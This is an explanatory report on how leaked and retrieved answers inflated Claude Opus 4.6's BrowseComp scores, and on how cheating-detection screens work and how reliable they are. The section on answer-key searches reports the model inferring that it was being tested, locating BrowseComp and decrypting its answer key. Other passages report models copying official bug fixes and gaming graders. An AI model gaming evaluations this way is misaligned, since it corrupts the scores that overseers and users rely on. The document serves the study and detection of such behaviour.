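# How retrieved answers affected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score

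## What BrowseComp measures and which scores were changed

On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores that it had published a month earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable language model. BrowseComp is a public test of 1,266 short-answer questions that an AI system must answer by searching the web. The score for single-agent runs, which use one instance of the model, fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The score for multi-agent runs, in which a coordinating instance hands the searching to other instances, fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

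Anthropic made the change because the model had received credit in some runs where it found the test's own answers instead of researching the questions. The company already used software to screen for such runs, and an improved version found cases that the original had missed.

Both corrections appear in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results and safety findings. Anthropic calls a run an "unintended solution" if the model got its answer from leaked answers or the test's own files instead of from research. The same entry uses harsher language for Anthropic's screening software, calling it a "cheating detection pipeline".

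The score reductions are small. One percentage point on BrowseComp is about 13 questions, so 0.24 points is three questions. How much three questions matter depends on what earns credit on the test and how much freedom the model had while taking it.

### What a question asks

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025. A typical question gives several clues about a person, place or thing and asks for its name. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper that introduces a newer test of the same kind, quotes part of a BrowseComp question that asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, among other clues. Each of these clues fits many institutions, and only the full set identifies one. The clues concern fixed historical facts, so the answer does not change from year to year.

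According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a different question-answering test, each BrowseComp question writer began with a known fact, which became the answer, and added conditions until only that fact met them all. This makes a question far harder to solve than to check, because checking an answer takes only a page or two per clue, while finding it from the clues may require going through hundreds of candidates.

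Writers then had to show that their question was hard enough. According to *LakeQA*, up to five simple search-engine queries had to fail to reveal the answer, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and OpenAI's deep research agent, had to fail to answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

People still find these questions difficult. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that human annotators using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they were given. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Opus 4.6 scores well above 30% with or without the correction.

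### How grading works

BrowseComp grades only the model's final answer. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, rebuilt the test on a fixed collection of web pages and kept its grading method. A second language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in their version) decides whether the answer matches the reference answer. It can accept a different date format or a variant spelling, which an exact text comparison would reject. The model must also state its confidence as a percentage, which researchers use to measure how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. This percentage doesn't affect the score, which is the share of questions answered correctly.

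This procedure doesn't check how a model reached its answer, so a model that spends hours eliminating candidates gets the same credit as one that copies the answer from a leaked list. The grader could not easily check this with the material it has because, as Chen and colleagues note, the original dataset contains only questions and answers, without the web pages that support them. Finding out how a model reached an answer requires reading the transcript, which is the full record of the run, including the model's queries, the pages it opened and its answer.

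Chen and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with web search, to find pages supporting all 1,266 BrowseComp answers. It produced no usable evidence for 124 of them, and for another 137 the researchers could not retrieve every page it cited. Student annotators checked the remaining 1,005 and passed 830. The most common reason for rejection was that o3's pages did not support every clue and the annotators could not find enough further evidence with reasonable effort. The 175 rejected answers may still be correct, but the rejections suggest that the evidence for some BrowseComp questions is much harder to find than the answer key.

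### Why the test can leak its own answers

BrowseComp gives the model access to the live web, where the test itself is also available. Researchers commonly release tests on public platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub so that others can run them and compare results. A search agent can reach those platforms, as well as the papers, forum threads and copies that accumulate around a well-known test. The writers checked that a few simple searches did not reveal the answer, but they did so before publication, so the check does not cover copies posted later.

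This problem is called search-time contamination. It occurs when a model encounters a test's questions or answers through web search while taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three grades of it in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*.

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include addresses that carry the name of the test or the identifier of a question. The model has not yet opened anything, but its search has drifted from the subject towards the test.
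- **Question-context leakage:** the model retrieves a page with the wording of the question, or the source passage behind it, but without the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page holds the question and its answer together, and research shrinks to copying.

By these definitions, scholarly discussion of a test can contaminate it. A paper that quotes a BrowseComp question as an illustration, as *LiveBrowseComp* does in part, could cause question-context leakage if an agent's search returned it. A query that repeats the question's phrasing might be enough to find the paper, even if the agent was not looking for the test.

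Wang and colleagues measured the effect on six sets of medical questions, mainly with an open search agent called Tongyi DeepResearch. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent got 97.5% of the questions right when it had retrieved a page with the answer but no page with only the question's context. It got 84.4% right when its search results had only pointed towards the test or similar material. Across the tests, the researchers estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4%. Their comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. The figures do not apply to BrowseComp, because its questions were written for the test, whereas exam-preparation sites and forums have copied medical exam questions for years. However, the same mechanism applies to BrowseComp. Wang and colleagues also saw stronger signs of contamination in older tests, probably because search engines and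 websites have had longer to index and copy them. If that is the reason, BrowseComp will become more contaminated as it ages.

Leaks of this sort differ from the older worry about training contamination, in which a test's questions or answers appear in the model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways tests lose their value, groups search-time leaks under "acquired" contamination, along with cases where a model reads answers from files in its test environment. Acquired contamination depends on what the system does during the test, not on overlap between the test and the training data. A developer could therefore remove every trace of BrowseComp from the training data and still have the problem. The same model might also answer a question without seeing the leaked answer in one run and find it in the next, because it searched differently or the search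 engine returned other pages.

In two of the 1,266 tasks, Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a test and recovered the answers from the test's published files, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, which reports Anthropic's findings second-hand.

### The single-agent and multi-agent set-ups

The two corrected scores come from the same model in quite different setups, which Anthropic describes in the system card. Both setups use agentic search, in which the model decides over many steps what to look up, open and try next.

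In the single-agent runs, one instance of Opus 4.6 did all the work, using a search tool, a tool for fetching pages, and what Anthropic calls programmatic tool calling, which lets the model write and run code that uses its tools. A long search soon produces more text than a model can process at once, so Anthropic used context compaction. Whenever the working text reached 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the model summarized its earlier work and continued from the summary. It had to submit an answer once it reached a total limit of 10 million tokens, which was visible to the model. It used far fewer tokens on most questions, but Anthropic found that a higher limit helped on the hardest ones.

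Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 at maximum effort but turned off its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before responding, because the model did better on BrowseComp without it. The company tried several token limits, and the published 83.97% was the highest single-agent score.

In the multi-agent runs, a coordinating instance, which Anthropic calls the orchestrator, received the question. It could only start other instances, called subagents, and give them tasks. It could not search, fetch pages or run code itself. The subagents did the research with the same kinds of tools as in the single-agent runs, and each had a 200,000-token context window. Compaction applied to the orchestrator, again at 50,000 tokens, with a limit of 1 million tokens in total.

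The 1 million limit covers only the orchestrator, so it isn't necessarily a tighter budget than the single agent's 10 million. Anthropic gives a context size for each subagent but no limit on their number or combined use, which means a multi-agent run could take in far more text than the 1 million suggests. The card is also not quite consistent about thinking. According to its introduction to the BrowseComp results, all of them came from runs with thinking disabled, but according to its description of the multi-agent runs, the model adjusts its "thinking depth" to the difficulty of the task.

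Both setups gave the model access to the open web, the ability to run code and a great deal of time. These conditions are sensible for a test of persistence in research, but they also mean that a hard question can lead to a very long run, and each additional page the model reads is another chance to find a leaked answer.

### From release to correction

In the release announcement, which *LiveBrowseComp* dates to 5 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 performed better than any other model on BrowseComp. The system card came out the same month, and Anthropic revised it several times. The first changes, on 6 and 10 February, were mostly to wording and links. On 17 February, Anthropic lowered the model's score with search tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved detection pipeline had flagged three more instances of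 cheating. Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp score on 6 March, the second such correction in three weeks.

On the same day, Anthropic also corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model whose system card is dated 17 February. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 gives the same reason, and the reductions are larger than those for Opus 4.6.

| Model and set-up | Original score | Score from 6 March 2026 | Change in percentage points |
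|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single-agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | −0.24 |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | −0.24 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single-agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | −0.71 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | −0.55 |

Opus 4.6's single-agent and multi-agent scores fell by the same amount, so the multi-agent set-up kept its 2.84-point advantage. The original version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives the multi-agent score, rounded, as 86.8%, and the revised version gives it as 86.6%. Both versions have covers dated "February 2026", so the quickest way to tell them apart is to look for the changelog, which only the revised version has.

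## Finding the runs that retrieved an answer

Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 1.11 million tokens per BrowseComp question, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. One pass through all 1,266 questions therefore produces about 1.4 billion tokens of transcripts, far more than a team of people could read.

Anthropic has software read the runs first. Its system card for Opus 4.6 describes this procedure for Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question test whose score Anthropic had corrected in February, but not for BrowseComp.

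### The procedure for Humanity's Last Exam

Opus 4.6 took the exam once without tools and once with web search, page fetching and code execution. Only the version with tools could expose the model to answers on the web, and Anthropic screened that version in four steps:

1. The search and page-fetching tools applied a blocklist of web addresses, including sites that host the exam's questions.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, read every transcript. It flagged those in which Opus 4.6 appeared to have taken an answer from a page about the exam.
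3. Anthropic's staff read every transcript that Sonnet 4.5 had flagged.
4. Where they confirmed the problem, they changed the grade to incorrect.

The model is allowed to search, so finding the answer online is not enough to flag a run. A chemistry page that contains the needed fact is a legitimate source, but a forum thread that discusses the exam question is not. The same distinction is essential for BrowseComp, because legitimate runs there also tend to end on a page that contains the answer.

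Human reviewers check only the runs that Sonnet 4.5 flags. They can clear a run flagged by mistake, but if Sonnet 4.5 misses a run that copied a leaked answer, that answer still counts as correct in the score.

The screen missed three cases that Anthropic corrected for in February. They accounted for 0.12 percentage points, and the correction lowered the exam score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Anthropic does not explain in the changelog how it improved the screen to catch them. It therefore already knew, when it made the BrowseComp correction on 6 March, that its original screening had missed cases on another test.

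Anthropic used the same four steps for Sonnet 4.6. For Mythos Preview, it used Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.5 to read the transcripts. The Mythos Preview card uses Opus 4.6's corrected BrowseComp score, but its results table still lists the model's uncorrected exam score with tools, 53.1%.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a screen works. Recall is the share of real cases that the screen flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

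- recall = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases
- precision = real cases flagged ÷ all cases flagged

Suppose 12 runs copied a leaked answer and a screen flags 10 runs, 9 of them correctly. The screen's recall is 9 out of 12, or 75%, and its precision is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its miss rate is 100% minus its recall, or 25%.

In a procedure like the one for Humanity's Last Exam, low precision mostly takes up staff time, because reviewers discard the false flags. Low recall makes the published score too high. Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Reviewers already check the flagged transcripts, which is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires someone to search the unflagged transcripts for cases the screen missed.

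### What Anthropic discloses about the BrowseComp screen

Almost all of the revised Opus 4.6 card's information about the BrowseComp screen is in its changelog. Besides the corrected scores, the entry records that the improved pipeline flagged 3 additional cases in the single-agent runs and 11 in the multi-agent runs. Anthropic rechecked only the single-agent configuration with the best score.

This affects the charts that show how scores rise with the token limit, since only the highest point got the new screen. The Sonnet 4.6 card, which has the same restriction, gives scores of 64.69% with a limit of 1 million tokens, 69.67% with 3 million and 74.01% with 10 million. Anthropic corrected the last figure by 0.71 points but did not recheck the other two. The distortion is small compared with the rise of more than nine points and, if anything, makes the longer runs look slightly less useful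 than they were.

The card does not include the detection rule, so it is unclear how Anthropic treats a run in which the model works out the answer honestly and then finds a leaked copy while checking it. The term "unintended solution" suggests that the answer must have come from the leak, but a screen could also flag any run that opened a page with the answer. Anthropic also does not say which model read the BrowseComp transcripts or whether people confirmed the flags, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam.

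Anthropic also does not report the improved pipeline's false-alarm rate or how many cases it still misses. The pipeline found more cases than the original, but the size of the improvement is unclear because Anthropic does not say how many single-agent cases the original caught. Three more cases would be a minor gap if the original had caught thirty, but if it had caught only one, it would have missed most of them.

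Anthropic has published more about a different detector. For the Mythos Preview card, it used a Claude-based auditor to estimate the probability that a model had memorized its solution to a programming problem, then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off. At its reference cut-off, which it chose to favor recall, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems in each test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Readers can use the recalculated scores to see how much the conclusion depends on the filter without knowing its exact error rates. Anthropic published nothing similar for the BrowseComp screen in the Opus 4.6 card, and the BrowseComp section of the Mythos Preview card does not describe any screen for answers retrieved during the test.

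### How Wang and colleagues detect a leak

The June 2026 study by Wang and colleagues gives the kind of detail missing from Anthropic's account. They built a separate detector for each of their three grades of search-time contamination.

| Type of leak | What the detector examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | Addresses in the search results | Known hosts of test material, or the names of tests |
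| Question-context leakage | Text of the pages that the agent opened | A long unbroken stretch of the question's wording, without the answer |
| Explicit answer leakage | The same text, plus the question and the correct answer | The question's exact wording paired with the correct answer |

The address detector is very broad. Its list covers all of GitHub, and it matches addresses containing words such as "quiz", "question" or "test". On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, about three-quarters of the questions had at least one match. These matches are poor evidence that the agent gained anything. On MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, the agent correctly answered 88.0% of the questions with a match and 92.8% of those without one. A developer who failed every run with a suspicious address in its search results would throw out many answers that the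 agent had reached legitimately.

For question-context leakage, the detector finds the longest string of characters shared by the question and the page, and divides its length by the length of the question. This catches copies of the question on sites that nobody had listed, but it doesn't show whether the page also contains the answer.

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, checks pages for contamination. The researchers instruct it to report contamination only if the page contains long verbatim passages from the question and explicitly pairs them with the correct answer. These criteria exclude similar questions about a patient of a different age, unanswered copies of the question, and clinical guidelines from which a reader could deduce the answer.

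This rule is strict enough to avoid most false alarms, but it would miss a paraphrased version of a leaked question. To work on BrowseComp, it would also have to check the code that the model ran and the output of that code. In the two Opus 4.6 tasks that The Decoder described, the model got its answers by decrypting the test's published files. The question's wording is unreadable in an encrypted file, so a detector that checked only the retrieved text would find no match.

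Wang and colleagues checked the explicit-answer detector against human judgment on two of their tests. For Medbullets, a set of 298 practice questions for medical licensing exams, people labeled the first 160 questions. Against those labels, the detector had 83.3% recall and 100% precision. MedQA was too large for this, so people checked only the cases the detector flagged, and found 94.85% precision. There is no recall figure for MedQA because nobody searched the rest of it for missed cases.

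The 83.3% recall figure is based on very few cases. The detector flagged explicit answers at only ten steps in all of Medbullets and made no false alarms in the labeled part, so it must have caught either 5 of 6 real cases or 10 of 12. For 10 of 12, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 52% to 98%, and for 5 of 6 it is wider. The precision figures are more reliable because the MedQA check covered 39 flagged steps.

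### What leaked answers did to the agent's results

Wang and colleagues found that the agent's provisional answers became much more accurate immediately after it retrieved an explicit leaked answer. On MedQA, 8% were correct at the step where the agent found the leak and 90% at the next step. On MedMCQA, the share rose from 19% to 79%. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted steps with no provisional answer as wrong.

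They also used a statistical model from medical research that estimates how an event changes the chance of an outcome over time. Once the agent had found an explicit answer, its chance of reaching the correct answer at any given step was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high as without one, depending on the test. Seeing only the question's wording did not consistently help, and on some tests it was associated with slower progress.

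On four of the five tests with an estimate, an agent that had opened a page with the question but not the answer was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to retrieve the answer at a later step. Someone with limited time for reading transcripts could start with the runs that opened such a page.

The study's best-known number, inflation of up to 4%, is less certain than these results. It refers to HLE-149, a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on the full set (24.8%) and on the 77 questions where no search result matched the address list (20.8%). The detector found explicit answers for only three of the 149 questions. The agent got all three right, so these known leaks can account for at most two percentage points. The rest of the gap comes from questions where the agent had seen only a suspicious address or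 part of the question's context. The agent got 16 of the 77 unmatched questions right and 21 of the 72 matched ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A high leak rate may also raise a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Its accuracy was only slightly higher with web search (99%) than without (97%), because the underlying model could already answer nearly all of the questions. BrowseComp questions are much harder to answer without searching, so a leaked answer is more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

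Two other commercial agents had lower leak rates on the same 100 questions. The rate was 9% for Step Deep Research, whose search tools may be more oriented towards Chinese sources, and zero for Valyu, which appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed. But when the researchers gave Valyu 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles, they found leaks on most of them. The paper gives the rate as 65% in one place and 78% in another. The leak rate depends on whether the agent can search the material that the test came from, which for BrowseComp is the open web.

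All of this evidence comes from medical and closely related science questions, most of them multiple-choice. Nearly all of the detailed analysis concerns one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which the researchers chose partly because it exposes its full search history. They tested commercial systems on far fewer questions because of the cost, $200 for Gemini alone. Tongyi's runs were fairly short, averaging 6 to 16 steps per question, depending on the test. A detector that works well on short runs may do worse on a BrowseComp run of a million tokens.

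### From detected cases to real ones

A small calculation shows why recall matters for the BrowseComp correction. It is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published the recall of its screen. Suppose that the screen had the same 83.3% recall as the detector of Wang and colleagues on Medbullets, and that all 11 flagged multi-agent cases were real. The estimated total is then

11 ÷ 0.833 ≈ 13.2

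or about 13 real cases, two of which the screen missed. If recall were only 52%, the low end of the range for 10 out of 12, the same 11 detections would imply about 21 real cases.

The calculation doesn't work for the three single-agent cases because it requires the total number of detections, and the number of others that the original pipeline had already caught is unknown.

### Audits by outside evaluators

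Evaluators outside the AI companies have started to screen transcripts in much the same way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, built an AI tool to search the logs of its own past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman published the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* in December 2025. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and its implementation, in a way that invalidates the measurement.

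"Solution contamination" means that a model gets hold of information that gives away the solution, while "grader gaming" means that it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. Retrieving a BrowseComp answer is solution contamination. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, models searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers, and at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to this. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, at least 0.1% of the logs contained a success due to looking up a newer version of the code. Grader gaming reached 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

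Hamin and Edelman label all of these rates lower bounds. Anthropic's three additional single-agent cases make up 0.24% of the BrowseComp questions, which is in the same range as the contamination rates. The comparison is loose because the tests differ and Anthropic's three cases are only those its first screen missed.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also explains how CAISI made its tool more reliable. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewer models, for example by asking them to flag any internet search. People then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the instructions. CAISI combined the verdicts of several models because a single model produces occasional false positives and false negatives, and it kept the human labels so that it could test later versions of the tool against them.

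The reviewers got much better at recognizing unintended solutions when CAISI gave them the intended one. That would be difficult to do for BrowseComp because the dataset doesn't include supporting pages, so a reviewer model has no known legitimate solution to compare with the run.

The most detailed error rates come from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers wrote instructions for "scanners", language models that read transcripts and look for specific flaws. One scanner looked for access to information that let a model pass without doing the intended task, such as a leaked answer or a solution on the web. The researchers ran it on 1,081 transcripts from coding, research, cybersecurity and customer-service tests, and people graded 333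 of them.

| Scanner model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 62% |
| Flag if either model flags | 75% | 37% |

Sonnet 4.6 missed more than half of the cases, even though it is newer than Sonnet 4.5, the model Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's screen may have done better, because Anthropic was looking for something narrower on a single test, while Mohl and colleagues used one set of instructions for very different tests and did not seriously try to optimize the scanners. They regard their results as a reasonable lower bound on what scanners can do. Their human labels are also imperfect, because the graders could see the scanners' output as they worked and may have missed cases in long transcripts.

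The scanners found real leaks. In one SWE-bench Verified run, Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's history, found the official bug fix and copied it, including the comments. In CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce published research, a model read a graph's labels from the plotting code without running the analysis. But the scanners also flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because looking for hidden information is part of that task. Searching the web is also part of the task in BrowseComp, so a scanner with careless instructions could wrongly flag ordinary searches there.

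False alarms become a bigger problem when real cases are rare. The published rates imply that roughly one in seven of Mohl and colleagues' transcripts involved improper access to answers. On BrowseComp the share may be closer to one in a hundred. If 13 of 1,266 transcripts were real cases, the Sonnet 4.6 scanner, which wrongly flagged about 5% of clean transcripts, would find 5 or 6 of them and produce about 63 false alarms. The GPT-5.4 scanner would find 9 and produce about 200 false alarms. People could check that many flags, but if they didn't, the correction would lower the score far too much.

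The scanners were also more likely to flag runs in which the model tried to get around the task than runs in which it made an honest attempt. This could matter for BrowseComp, where a model can come across a leaked answer by accident. A run in which the answer appears in one search result among hundreds is harder to recognize than one in which the model says it is taking a test and looks for the answer key.

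AISI also uses transcript analysis to find problems other than cheating. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, Wynne and Ududec (2025) argue that pass rates alone leave out much of what evaluators need to know about an agent. According to Mohl and colleagues, Wynne and Ududec's audit covered 6,390 transcripts and found, among other problems, a model that refused about 30% of its tasks through the answer-submission tool. In a pass rate, those refusals would count as failures of ability. Mohl and colleagues also describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project with 21,730 runs by nine models on nine tests, where transcript analysis exposed a data leak in one of the agents.

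None of these projects reports recall for BrowseComp, and measuring it would take a lot of work. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 100 confirmed cases. If 10% of transcripts contain a case, people have to read around 1,000 transcripts to find 100. At 1%, they have to read around 10,000, which is nearly eight complete passes through BrowseComp. It would take less work to plant leaked answers in some runs and count how many the screen finds. Mohl and colleagues created such artificial cases while developing their scanners, but left them out of the final measurements. Planted leaks may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this method would probably overestimate recall.

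Publishing transcripts would let other people look for missed cases. CAISI points to SWE-bench, whose public repository holds the logs of models on its leaderboard. After someone discovered that models could look up future fixes in a project's history, community members used those logs to check how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

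## Counting the runs

Reports about Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp give the number of affected runs as 2, 3, 11, 16 or 18. All of these figures can be correct, because they count different things. A run could involve the test's answers in three ways:

- The model came across a leaked answer by chance while researching the question.
- The model went looking for the test's answer key and got the answer from it.
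- The model went looking for the answer key and failed to get it.

In the system card, Anthropic counts only runs that ended with a leaked answer: 3 more single-agent runs and 11 multi-agent runs. It does not separate accidental finds from deliberate searches, and it leaves out failed searches. The details missing from the card come from second-hand reports of the blog post that Anthropic published with the correction.

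### Searches for the answer key

The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 got its answer from the answer key in two multi-agent runs. The model began with ordinary research, which in one run used about 30 million tokens and covered dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it inferred that such a specific question might come from a test. It checked 122 questions from GAIA, another test for AI agents, and ruled it out. It went through other known tests and eventually sent subagents to look for BrowseComp and its decryption method.

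BrowseComp's answers are public but encrypted with XOR, a simple method that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble text. Opus 4.6 found the key in the test's public source code and wrote a decryption program, but its web tool could not process the encrypted file's format. The model then found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. This still counts as one case because the run was an attempt at a single question.

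In one of the two runs, the model confirmed the decrypted answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the answer directly. The first run is still not a fair success, because BrowseComp questions are meant to be hard to solve and easy to check.

The model tried the same strategy in 16 other tasks and failed, for a total of 18 deliberate searches. The Decoder attributes the failures to technical obstacles, such as a file in the wrong format or a site that required a login. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model was holding back. One successful run got past the file-format problem by finding another copy, so a model with slightly better tools might have succeeded more often.

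CAISI also found that models attempted to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. On Cybench, the set of cybersecurity challenges, every model it examined tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge solved, but none of these guesses worked. Only OpenAI's o3 and its newer model GPT-5 succeeded by finding solutions online, o3 in one case and GPT-5 in three.

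### Why failed searches cannot raise the score

If a model fails to open the answer key but still answers correctly, it got the answer from somewhere else.

A failed search can lower the score, however, because it uses up tokens the model could have used for research. In four cases, according to The Decoder, the search for the test completely replaced the search for the answer, and the model never gave a usable answer. These four are presumably among the 16 failures, since both successful runs produced answers. If the model would otherwise have answered all four correctly, the searches lowered its score by 0.32 percentage points, more than the 0.24 points Anthropic deducted. The actual loss is probably smaller. In the runs The Decoder describes, the model turned to the answer key only after long research had failed, so it might have missed these questions anyway.

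Even when a model finds a benchmark answer, the score may not change much. In *Glasseek*, a paper on building and testing search agents, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on BrowseComp for five openly available models. They looked for searches and page requests aimed at test material, then used a language model to check whether the returned content closely matched the question. For the questions with a leak, they compared each model's accuracy with and without protections that blocked test material.

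| Model | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, unprotected | Accuracy on those questions, protected | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |

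The overall drop is roughly

share of runs with a leak × (unprotected accuracy − protected accuracy)

For Agents-A1, this is 11.2% × (91.6 − 46.5), or about 5.1 points. BigBang-V1 had more than twice DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of leaks, but its score dropped by about the same amount because it could answer most of the affected questions without the leaks. The smallest drop, for Apodex-mini, is one or two questions and could easily be chance.

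For Opus 4.6, the 11 flagged multi-agent runs and the 16 failed searches add up to 27 runs, or 2.1% of the test, assuming that all 16 were multi-agent runs and none is among the 11. This equals the lowest share in the table, but Pang and colleagues counted a run only if the returned content matched the question, and many of the 16 failed searches would probably not meet that condition.

### Whether the 11 include the two successes

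In the card, Anthropic does not break down the 11 multi-agent cases. The clearest breakdown is in Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Eval Integrity Crisis*, a company blog post that summarizes Anthropic's findings. It gives a total of 11 problems in which the final answer came from test materials. In nine of them, the model happened to find a paper containing the question and answer while searching. In one of those nine, the paper was the top result of the model's first search. In the other two problems, the model decrypted the answer key.

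This is a second-hand account, but it fits the other evidence. The Decoder reports that both successful searches happened in the multi-agent set-up, and Anthropic's definition of an unintended solution includes answers taken from the test's own files. The two successes are therefore very probably among the 11, so adding them to get 13 would count them twice.

| What happened in the run | Reported number | Possible effect on the score |
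|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer found by chance (multi-agent) | 9 | Raises it |
| Deliberate search for the key, successful (multi-agent) | 2 | Raises it |
| Deliberate search for the key, unsuccessful | 16 | None, or lowers it |

If these were the only two successful searches in either set-up, the three additional single-agent cases were all chance finds.

The Decoder's article gives a rate of 0.87% for multi-agent runs, which corresponds to the 11 problems out of 1,266 in this breakdown where the model used a leaked answer, usually one it had found by chance. The article gives that rate, and 0.24% for single-agent runs, for "such cases" immediately after discussing the 18 deliberate searches, so readers could mistake it for the rate of deliberate searches. Those searches occurred on 1.42% of the problems and succeeded on only 0.16%.

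### How precise the two rates are

Both rates count questions, with one run per question:

- single-agent: 3 ÷ 1,266 = 0.24%
- multi-agent: 11 ÷ 1,266 = 0.87%

Counting steps instead would give higher numbers. Wang and colleagues found explicit leaked answers at 769 steps of their agent's MedMCQA runs, but these came from only 507 questions. In a multi-agent run, several subagents could find the same leak, and Anthropic would still have only one question to correct.

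With so few cases, chance has a large effect. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, are about 0.08% to 0.69% for the single-agent rate and 0.49% to 1.55% for the multi-agent rate. These intervals show how much the rates could vary if Anthropic repeated the test under the same conditions. They assume that leaks on different questions are independent, which may be wrong because one web page can leak several answers. They also do not account for cases the screen missed.

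The slight overlap between the intervals does not by itself show that the difference is due to chance. If the two set-ups had the same underlying rate and the 14 cases all involved different questions, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence for a real difference would be stronger if the three questions that leaked in the single-agent set-up were also among the 11. The set-ups would then differ on eight questions, all in the same direction, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Anthropic has not published which questions were affected.

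### Whether the comparison is fair

The multi-agent rate is 3.7 times the single-agent rate, but the two counts may not be comparable. In the changelog, Anthropic calls the 3 single-agent cases "additional" to those its original screening had caught, but does not use that word for the 11 multi-agent cases. The 11 may therefore be every known multi-agent case, while the 3 are only the newly discovered single-agent cases. Context Studios describes the 11 as a total, which supports this reading.

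In that case, 3.7 is the highest ratio the known cases allow. If the original screening caught three single-agent cases, the ratio would be 11 to 6, or about 1.8. If it caught eight, there would be no difference. The reported 0.24% is the full single-agent rate only if the original screening caught no single-agent cases.

The figures for Sonnet 4.6 are another reason for doubt. Anthropic used the same wording in that model's changelog on the same day, and again applied "additional" only to the single-agent cases.

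| Model | Single-agent cases described as additional | Multi-agent cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 3 (0.24%) | 11 (0.87%) | 3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (0.71%) | 11 (0.87%) | 1.2 |

For Sonnet 4.6, a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance. If the original screening had caught more than two single-agent cases, the single-agent rate would be higher than the multi-agent rate. If multi-agent setups had a large effect on Claude models in general, it should have appeared in Sonnet 4.6's results too.

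### Why multi-agent runs might find more answers

There are still good reasons to expect some difference. The simplest is that multi-agent runs can search more. A single agent had to answer once it reached 10 million tokens, so it could not have done the search that took 30 million.

Searching in parallel also creates more chances to find a leak. If each of *k* independent searches has a probability *p* of finding one, the probability that at least one of them does is

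1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *p* is 0.24%, about four searches are enough to reach 0.87%. Real subagents work on the same question and may send similar queries, so it would probably take more than four of them to reach 0.87%.

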